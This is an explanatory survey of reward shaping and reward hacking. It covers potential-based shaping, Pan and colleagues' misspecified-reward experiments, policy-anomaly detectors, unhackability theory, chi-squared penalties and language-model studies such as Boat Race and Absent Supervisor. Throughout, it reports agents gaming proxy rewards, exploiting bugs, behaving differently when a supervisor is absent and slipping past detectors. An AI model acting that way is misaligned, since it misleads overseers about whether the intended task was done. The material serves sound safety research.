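The proof requires the final state's potential to be zero, which designers can easily miss because a formula for $\Phi$ usually gives every state some value. Grześ constructs a case with two end states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the first and $1000\gamma$ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or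 about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use.

Counting the potential as zero wherever a trip stops, including when it runs out of time, fixes the problem. The same state can keep its usual potential on trips that pass through it. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the final step, but that does not work because the states just before the end can also differ in potential.

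Under this rule, a cart that stands at the start until time runs out receives a bonus of 12 on its last step, because its potential goes from −12 to 0. The idle cart gains no advantage, even though the bonus seems to reward failure, because a cart that delivers also collects 12 in bonuses.

Other researchers had shown that potential-based bonuses preserve the Nash equilibria of a game with several agents, which are the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Grześ shows that a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium.

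### What shaping does for training

The theorem is about which policy is best, but training may stop before it finds that policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how the bonus affects training. Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action there. Wiewiora proved that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonus but whose Q-values start higher by $\Phi(s)$, if both have the same experiences. Under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically.

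The bonus therefore amounts to a set of initial value estimates, which the designer can get wrong. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic values keep that growth polynomial, at least where actions have predictable effects. A poorly chosen potential does not change which policy is best, but the agent may take far longer to find that policy than it would with no bonus.

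The ideal potential is the best return the agent can still earn from each state. For the cart on the short route, this is 6 at the start, then 7, 8 and 9, and 0 once it has delivered. With the bonus included, every correct step earns 0 and every step back earns −2, so the cart would only need to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. For a grid on which moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that as the potential. On a grid with flags to collect in order, their estimate also counted the flags still to be collected.

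How much this helps on a real task is less clear. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most earlier studies of the method had used grids and other small systems, and compares it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to scaling, which fits the theory. Multiplying the cart's potential by ten does not change which route is best, while raising a plain bonus from 1 to 3 makes it more rewarding never to deliver. For a designer who would otherwise spend weeks adjusting weights, this lower sensitivity may matter more than faster training.

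*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls the theorem a significant breakthrough but still lists accidentally changing the optimal policy among the problems of reward design. Knox and colleagues think this problem can go unnoticed because a shaping reward may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. They advise designers to write down the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report the return from each. For a cart going back and forth under the plain bonus, the shaped return would keep rising while the return without the bonus would fall by 1 at every step.

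### A faithful copy of the wrong reward

Knox and colleagues warn that in research on shaping, "safe" means only that the bonus will not harm learning. It does not mean that nobody will get hurt. The theorem preserves the best policy under the original reward, whether or not that reward is good. The cart's original reward leaves out collisions, and with a potential-based bonus the short route through the ward still beats the long one, by 18 to 14. A cart with this bonus would hit people as often as one without it, and if the potential is well chosen, it would learn the short route after less practice.

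Adding the collision penalty of 100 lowers the short route's return to 13, so the cart takes the long route. CoastRunners would have needed a larger change because its score did not reward finishing the race. OpenAI's researchers would first have had to add a reward for winning, since a potential-based bonus preserves whichever behaviour is optimal under the existing reward.

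## What agents do with a misspecified reward

CoastRunners is one of many recorded cases of reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists several more. In a game of hide-and-seek with no penalty for leaving the play area, the hiding agents learned to run from the seekers endlessly. An agent that played Pong for a learned reward hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. These cases don't show how often a faulty reward leads to bad behaviour, or whether more capable agents do better or worse with one. Pan and colleagues therefore deliberately wrote faulty rewards and trained agents of varying capability on them.

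### Four tasks and nine faulty rewards

For each task, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward, a formula that stood for the designers' true objective, and one or more proxies that departed from it. The agents trained on a proxy alone, and the researchers then scored them on the true reward. All four tasks were simulations:

- **Traffic.** The agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
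- **COVID policy.** Each day the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing, which has five stages, in a population based on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes the agent decides how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of readings and doses.
- **Riverraid.** In this Atari game the agent flies a plane over a river and sees only the pixels on the screen.

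The proxy rewards contain three kinds of error. One is misweighting, in which the proxy has the right features but the wrong weights. For example, a traffic reward that penalizes acceleration too lightly allows too much carbon emission in exchange for shorter commutes. A cart's reward would have the same fault if its collision penalty were 50 when it should be 100.

In an ontological error, the proxy uses different features to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time as a measure of congestion. Pan and colleagues also use this label for a COVID reward that leaves out political cost, so the cart's missing collision term would belong here too. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

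| Task | Error | What the proxy does | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Deducts too little for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Deducts too little for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
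| COVID | Misweighting | Deducts too little for harm to health | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Deducts for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward than smaller ones. In four of those cases, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, and the agent's behaviour changed with it. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

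### The highway merge

The clearest example involves a highway on-ramp. The true reward depends on the average commute time of all cars, but the proxy uses their average speed instead. Both seem to reward smooth traffic.

Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other cars because the drivers behind had to make room. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. Cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so the average speed of all cars rose when the highway cars no longer had to slow down for merging. But the average commute became much longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

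A made-up example shows how rewarding an agent for average speed can lengthen the average commute. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 1 km to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars average 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stays put, the highway cars average 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. The average speed of all 21 cars is then 500/21, or about 23.8 metres per second, which is better than 20. But if the ramp car is still waiting after ten minutes, the average commute is already (20 × 40 + 600)/21, or about 67 seconds, compared with 50 if it had merged.

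The proxy fails here because a stationary car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. If there had been only one car on the highway and one on the ramp, holding the second car there would probably have lowered the average speed, and the agent would have learned to merge under the same proxy.

### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by increasing network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. In the COVID task, larger networks raised restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before intensive care units had filled up. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for public health and the economy. But strict rules with few visible signs of infection may provoke unrest, and the proxy had no term for this political cost. *Robust Optimization for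 Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reuses the task and lists a weight of 10 for political cost, the same as for infections, and only 0.1 for keeping restrictions low.

In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. Their true reward was the patient's expected cost, so this counts as a failure even though the patient was healthier. It is a failure for a patient who can't afford the insulin, but many others would presumably choose the treatment that the proxy reward produced.

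One of the Riverraid proxies did no harm. It rewarded survival and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game's score, which includes points for destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so their scores rose. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or moving forward.

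Pan and colleagues also tested other kinds of capability:

- **Training time.** With too little weight on smooth movement in Riverraid, both rewards rose at first. With further training, the proxy reward kept rising and the true reward fell.
- **Precision of actions.** In traffic, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. With finer rounding, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
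- **Quality of observations.** In the COVID task, more random testing gave the agent a better picture of the epidemic. The proxy reward showed no clear trend, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

The training-time test used a Riverraid proxy that larger networks had not made harmful, so the count of five out of nine depends on which capability the researchers vary. In the traffic and COVID tests, an engineer who watched only the proxy reward would have seen no sign of a problem.

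Pan and colleagues concluded that reward hacking would probably become more pronounced as models grew unless designers took countermeasures. They also warned that designers cannot rely on extrapolating from smaller agents, because behavior can shift suddenly, with little warning.

Their evidence for this was suggestive but narrow. The networks were small even for 2022, and the trusted example for the highway merge had a single hidden layer of four units. Three of the four sudden shifts came from the same traffic simulator. Network size is also an imperfect measure of capability, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, and a small network could presumably represent a strategy as simple as parking a car on a ramp. Since the researchers chose the proxies for their faults, the rate of five out of nine does not estimate how often rewards fail in practice. The study does establish that a more capable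 agent can do worse than a less capable one when both are trained on the same faulty reward.

### Good correlation, bad policy

Pan and colleagues checked whether these proxies were simply poor stand-ins for the true reward by running each agent 30 times and calculating the correlation between its proxy and true rewards. They tested a version of the agent from the first 1% of training and the version with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower for the later version but still clearly positive. Only the merge task with speed in place of commute time had a negative correlation. That task was among those with the most hacking, and proxies with very high correlations produced none, so the correlation is somewhat informative about hacking.

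The hospital cart shows how a proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a collision really costs 100, and consider three things the cart might do early in training:

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wander for 40 steps without delivering | −40 | −40 |
| Long route | 2 | 2 |
| Short route | 6 | 1 |

The correlation across these three behaviors is 0.995 because wandering is so much worse than either route. But a trained cart no longer wanders. It only chooses between the two routes, and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. A correlation that engineers measure early in training therefore mostly reflects mistakes that the agent will soon stop making.

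### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

If the true reward is hard to measure, designers need another way to notice that it has dropped. Pan and colleagues proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not optimal. The detector runs the new policy and regularly calculates each policy's probability of taking each action in the current situation. A large distance between the two sets of probabilities suggests that something may be wrong.

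They tested this on 74 policies from the traffic and COVID tasks, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases. Each detector measured either Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger distance and took its average or range over a run. The percentages below are the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, with 50% expected from guessing.

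| Faulty reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

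Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The detectors that used the average distance from the trusted policy did little better than guessing on the highway merge task where speed replaced commute time in the reward. The bad behaviour in that task is a car that never moves. The detector that used the range of distances worked best for COVID, probably because a policy that imposes restrictions early differs sharply from the trusted one on only a few days, which an average would hide.

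Even the better scores are based on few policies. The misweighted merge task has three acceptable policies and seven problematic ones, which makes 21 pairs, so 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms. All three detectors got 0.824 on this task, the same score they would get by flagging all ten policies as problematic.

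The training objective could also penalise behaviour that a detector flags as suspicious. Pan and colleagues point out that training would then push the policy towards behaviour the detector misses, so the detector would have to remain accurate under that pressure.

### Later tests of capability

Researchers have since studied the same question in much larger networks, mostly language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid tasks from 2017. In Boat Race, the model earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden true reward measures progress round the track. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but lowers the hidden reward every time. Before training, models of all four sizes scored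 near the bottom on both rewards, so any gap between the two rewards that appeared later came from training.

In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 and the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward stayed near 0 in the smallest models. At 7 billion parameters, it reached about 10 in two of three runs, with an observed reward of about 25. At 14 billion, it reached about 25, with an observed reward of about 40. By these rounded figures, the gap between the two rewards is about 15 at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower in the largest model. They also stopped the 14-billion runs on these two tasks before training fully converged.

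Here, larger models did no worse on the true reward, and in Absent Supervisor they did better. The results may differ from those in the highway merge because the exploit is easier to find. In the merge task only larger networks found it, whereas stepping back and forth is so easy that even the smallest language model discovered it straight away, which left larger models little room to hack more.

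Studies of language models have found reward hacking both increasing and decreasing with capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking appeared only above a certain model size in its environment, much like the sudden shifts of 2022. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on tests the researchers held back. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores because their programs more often worked as a whole, but even the strongest still had a gap. Capability seems to help an agent both find loopholes and do the intended task, and the balance depends on which of these the faulty reward makes easier.

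### Repairing the reward with feedback

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a way to fix such rewards without rewriting them by hand. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction $g$, which can raise or lower the reward for any move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ by an action $a$:

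$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The repair proceeds in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the plain proxy.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy several times each.
3. Ask someone to compare runs from the two policies and say which is better.
4. Fit $g$ to all the answers so far, then return to step 1.

The fit assumes that a person prefers run A to run B with probability $\sigma(R_A - R_B)$, where $R$ is a run's return and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that goes from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, people almost always prefer a run with a much higher return, and they are equally likely to choose either of two runs with the same return. Many corrections could explain the same answers, so the method favors corrections that stay close to zero where the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly. Where the proxy is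 wrong, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, because most known cases of hacking involve a reward that is too high for something.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this on the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks, and on a grid where an agent should water tomatoes but a sprinkler square makes them all look watered. In the glucose task they swapped Pan and colleagues' rewards, so that treatment cost was the proxy and the patient's health was the true objective. They generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking people. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and the tomato grid, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for COVID. The COVID comparisons paired each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of the other.

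After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than the alternatives on every task except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later extended the evaluation to nine random seeds. On the three tasks other than traffic, their method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. No alternative significantly beat it on any task once the comparisons had begun.

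The tomato grid shows why the alternatives struggled. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch rewarded every visit to a tomato, so the agent stayed beside one instead of watering the rest. Another method corrected the proxy using only runs of the agent's own policy. These all headed for the sprinkler, so the comparisons never covered tomatoes in the other half of the grid. A reference policy supplies different behaviour to compare with the agent's, and an untrained one that acted at random worked about as well as a sensible one.

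The repair has limits. In the glucose task, performance deteriorated when a new policy trained on the repaired reward for much longer than policies had trained during the repair. In the tomato grid, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the answers. For example, a pair with a 90% chance of a correct label then had only a 75% chance. The method also couldn't repair a proxy that was a random network with no information about the task.

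Rare accidents would pose a further difficulty. Suppose the hospital cart's designers compare a short trip that hit someone with a trip round the ward, and prefer the detour. Their answer shows that a collision is worse than four extra steps, so any penalty above 4 gets the ranking right, and a penalty of 20 fits the answer almost perfectly. But the short route causes a collision only once in 20 trips on average, so the cart changes its route only when the penalty exceeds 80. The designers would do better to compare batches of 100 trips. A batch by the short route saves 400 steps and has five collisions on average, so preferring the detours would show that a collision is worse than 80 extra steps.

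Liu and colleagues deal with faulty rewards without asking for comparisons. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. As in inverse reward design, the agent prepares for the worst case, here by maximising the worst true reward compatible with that assumption. The agent therefore earns proxy reward but is penalised for straying from what the reference policy does, because the correlation was assumed only for the states and actions that policy visits. The weight of the penalty relative to the proxy reward is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is about 0.5 for a correlation of 0.9 and 3.2 for a correlation of 0.3.

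On the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks, this method gave better worst-case results than an earlier one that also penalises straying but relies on a single proxy, and the true reward remained competitive. However, designers have to guess $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers know. It was less robust when the true reward included features missing from the proxy, such as political cost.

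## Why optimising a proxy reward fails

Some of Pan and colleagues' faulty rewards did no harm, so designers would like to know in advance which proxies are safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues start from a strict criterion. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable. The definition assumes nothing about the path training takes, because researchers can rarely predict it.

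### Almost every pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, because swapping a rewarded room for the kitchen never gains the owner more than it loses. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more.

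A proxy that gives equal reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although those two rooms are worth only 2.5.

This robot's policies are deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same situation. Most neural-network policies are stochastic, which means they give each action a probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two trivial cases, when one of the rewards gives every policy the same return or when both rewards rank all policies identically.

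The reason is that return is linear in visits. Write $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The return under a reward $R$ is then

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If a policy's visits are an average of two other policies' visits, its return is therefore the average of their returns. Suppose the hospital cart can also refuse a trip, for a return of 0, and a collision has a true reward of −50.

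| Choice | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the trip | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 2 | 2 |
| Short route | 6 | 3.5 |

The two rewards rank these three choices in the same order. But a cart that tosses a coin between refusing and taking the short route has a proxy return of 3 and a true return of 1.75. Compared with always taking the long route, it does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. The same happens for any probability of taking the short route between 1/3 and 4/7. The two rewards rank every mixture identically if and only if the proxy, like the true reward, makes the short route worth exactly 1.75 times the long one.

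In the general argument, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and policies with equal return lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards aren't parallel, moving in some directions raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. These moves are possible whenever a policy's action probabilities can be shifted slightly in any direction. The result therefore holds for any set of policies with some volume, including the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy and the set that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but the designers still have to find it.

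The cart also shows how strict the definition is. With a collision cost of 50, the short route is the best policy for both the proxy and the true reward, so full training would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training would probably never find. They give the example of a dishwashing agent that solves climate change. They conclude that designers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

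### When omitted features compete with counted ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied proxies that include only some of the features in the true reward. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, optimising such a proxy can push the true reward arbitrarily low if there is both decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. The first means that each further unit of a feature adds less value than the last, and the second that each further unit of one feature takes more away from the others.

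A made-up trade-off for the cart meets both conditions. Let $x$ be its deliveries per hour and $y$ a score for how quiet the wards are, with $x^2+y^2=100$. Going from 6 to 8 deliveries lowers the quiet score from 8 to 6, and going from 8 to 10 lowers it to 0. The proxy counts only deliveries, while the true value is $\log_2 x+\log_2 y$, so halving either feature lowers the true value by 1.

| Deliveries per hour | Quiet score | True value |
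|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 9.99 | 0.45 | 2.2 |

More deliveries are worth the extra noise up to about 7 an hour. Beyond that they aren't, but the proxy keeps rewarding them, and the true value falls without limit as deliveries approach 10 an hour. This result depends on the assumptions. If faster deliveries made no extra noise, leaving noise out of the reward would do no harm. The original cart, which ignores collisions, can't exceed 50 collisions in every 1,000 trips by optimising its routes, because no route on its map saves more time by causing more collisions.

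### Correlation with a reference policy

Neither result shows how to use a proxy that is imperfect but sensible. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the unhackability criterion too restrictive and propose a weaker one. They argue that designers usually have a typical behaviour in mind and choose a reward that captures their objective for that behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally.

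Their definition begins with a reference policy, which they call the base policy. It could be a model of human driving or, for a chatbot, the language model before reinforcement learning. The policy's visit distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ is the share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward $R$ over this distribution is $r > 0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

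This correlation does not constrain the proxy in situations that the reference policy never reaches, and training may well lead the policy into one of them. In the highway merge, for example, the agent kept a car on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Laidlaw and colleagues checked five tasks: traffic, COVID, glucose, the tomato grid and a chatbot. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. Once a policy had trained on the proxy, the correlation broke down and true reward fell below the reference level.

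### How far the policy can safely move

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar situations, an obvious remedy is to penalise the policy for visiting them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that gives the size of the penalty:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

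Here $J(\pi,R)$ is the average of reward $R$ over the situations that policy $\pi$ visits. The standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ measure how much each reward varies under the reference policy. The left side is therefore the gain in true reward, in units of its usual variation, and the first term in the brackets is the same for the proxy. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the visits have shifted:

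$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1$$

It is 0 if the two policies visit the same situations equally often, and grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations the reference policy rarely visits. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy visits any situation the reference policy never visits.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that the true reward explains and a remainder. Both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, so the remainder has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can rise by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\times\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when the visits change. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the part tied to the true reward.

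Designers can't measure the left side, so they maximise the right. After removing constants, training becomes

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

No penalty is needed if the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward, but the penalty must grow as the correlation weakens. If the right side of the bound is above zero, the true reward has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training may fail to find a policy that meets this condition.

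### The penalty applied to the cart

In a small numerical example, each of the cart's trips is a single choice, and a collision carries a penalty of 100. The reference policy takes the long route on 80% of trips and the short route on 10%. On the other 10%, it goes round the ward slowly, taking 12 steps.

| Trip | Share under reference policy | Proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
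| Slow | 10% | −2 | −2 |
| Long route | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Short route | 10% | 6 | 1 |

The reference policy averages 2 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 1.20 and a correlation of 0.56. The penalty strength is therefore $\lambda = 1.79\times\sqrt{1-0.56^2}\approx 1.49$. For a cart that always takes the short route, $\chi^2 = 1/0.1-1 = 9$, so the penalty is $1.49\times\sqrt{9}$, or about 4.46.

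| Policy | Proxy reward | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Proxy minus penalty | True reward | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 5 |
| Short route only (best for the proxy) | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 24% short, 76% long (best with the penalty) | 2.98 | 0.56 | 2.15 | 1.76 | 12 |
| Long route only (best for the true reward) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 0 |

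Without the penalty, the cart ends up worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking. With the penalty, it stops dawdling and improves on the reference policy. The bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.18, and the actual gain is 0.26. But the cart now crosses the ward more than twice as often as before, and collisions rise from 5 to 12 per 1,000 trips. Average true reward still rises because the time saved outweighs the additional collisions.

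Always taking the long route is truly the best policy, but it has the lowest score in the penalised column. It does no better on the proxy than the reference policy, so the cart would incur a penalty for switching to it without gaining any proxy reward.

Suppose instead that the designers let the cart's policy move gradually further from the reference policy, and that the cart always collects as much proxy reward as the distance allows. The proxy reward rises throughout. True reward first rises from 1.5 to 1.8 as the slow trips disappear, then falls as short trips replace long ones. It drops below 1.5 once short trips make up more than half of all trips.

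Gao and colleagues (2022) studied curves of this shape, called overoptimisation curves, for language models. The proxy in such work is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's responses. People can't rate every response during training, so a larger, more robust reward model stands in for the true reward. The language model's true score first rises with the proxy score, then falls as training on the proxy continues.

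### Action probabilities or visits

Chatbot developers were already using a different penalty for straying from a reference policy. They measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities of the trained policy and the reference policy, which is the average logarithm of their ratio. It is easy to compute because both networks output the probability of each word. Laidlaw and colleagues object to two features of this penalty.

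One weakness of a KL penalty on action probabilities is that it compares actions instead of the states the agent visits. Over a long task, small changes in action probabilities can greatly change where the agent ends up. For example, the cart might be near a ramp that it can't climb back up. At each step, it has a 0.01% chance of turning down the ramp under the reference policy and a 1% chance under the new policy. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.04, but after 100 steps the chance that the cart has gone down the ramp is 63%, compared with 1% under the reference policy. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a general guarantee like theirs.

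A chatbot's single response is an exception because the conversation so far doesn't depend on the policy, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two comparisons to differ once language models were trained on longer conversations or with tools.

They also object to the logarithm in the KL divergence. If the reference policy took the short route on one trip in ten, a cart that always took it would have a KL divergence of 2.3 and a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 3. If the reference policy took it on one trip in a million, the KL divergence would be 13.8 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ would be about 1,000. A large proxy reward can then outweigh the KL divergence much more easily than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

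The visit distributions of a neural-network policy have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between them:

1. Run both policies and record the states and actions that each one visits.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy a record came from. Its output estimates the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward wherever this ratio is high.
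4. Update the policy on the adjusted reward, then repeat with fresh runs.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, including for negative numbers. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | COVID | Glucose | Tomato grid | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
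| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Each penalty prevented the collapse that came from training on the proxy alone. The choice between them mattered most for glucose, where the KL penalty gave no improvement on the reference policy and the penalty on visits achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The chatbot column has no result for the true reward because the large reward model that stood in for it could also be hacked under enough optimisation.

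Laidlaw and colleagues got these results under favourable conditions, because they used the true reward to choose each penalty strength. Liu and colleagues object that a designer who can't measure the true reward can't do this. However, the $\chi^2$ penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than the KL penalty on actions, so a rough guess may be good enough.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

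The designers can't work out the cart's true reward from the correlation of 0.56 alone. If slow trips were worth 2, long ones 1 and short ones 5, the average, the spread and the correlation with the proxy would be the same as before, but the cart should then always take the short route.

The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues, which maximises the lowest true reward that fits the correlation, allows for both. Write $m$ for the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Apart from constants, the worst case is

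$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

The $m^2$ is new in this formula. A policy must change its visits somewhat to earn more proxy reward, and the formula penalises only the change beyond that minimum. For the cart, the best policy takes the short route on 20% of trips and the long route on the rest. It earns a true reward of 1.8 in both cases above, slightly more than the 1.76 from the earlier penalty, but collisions still double from 5 to 10 per 1,000 trips.

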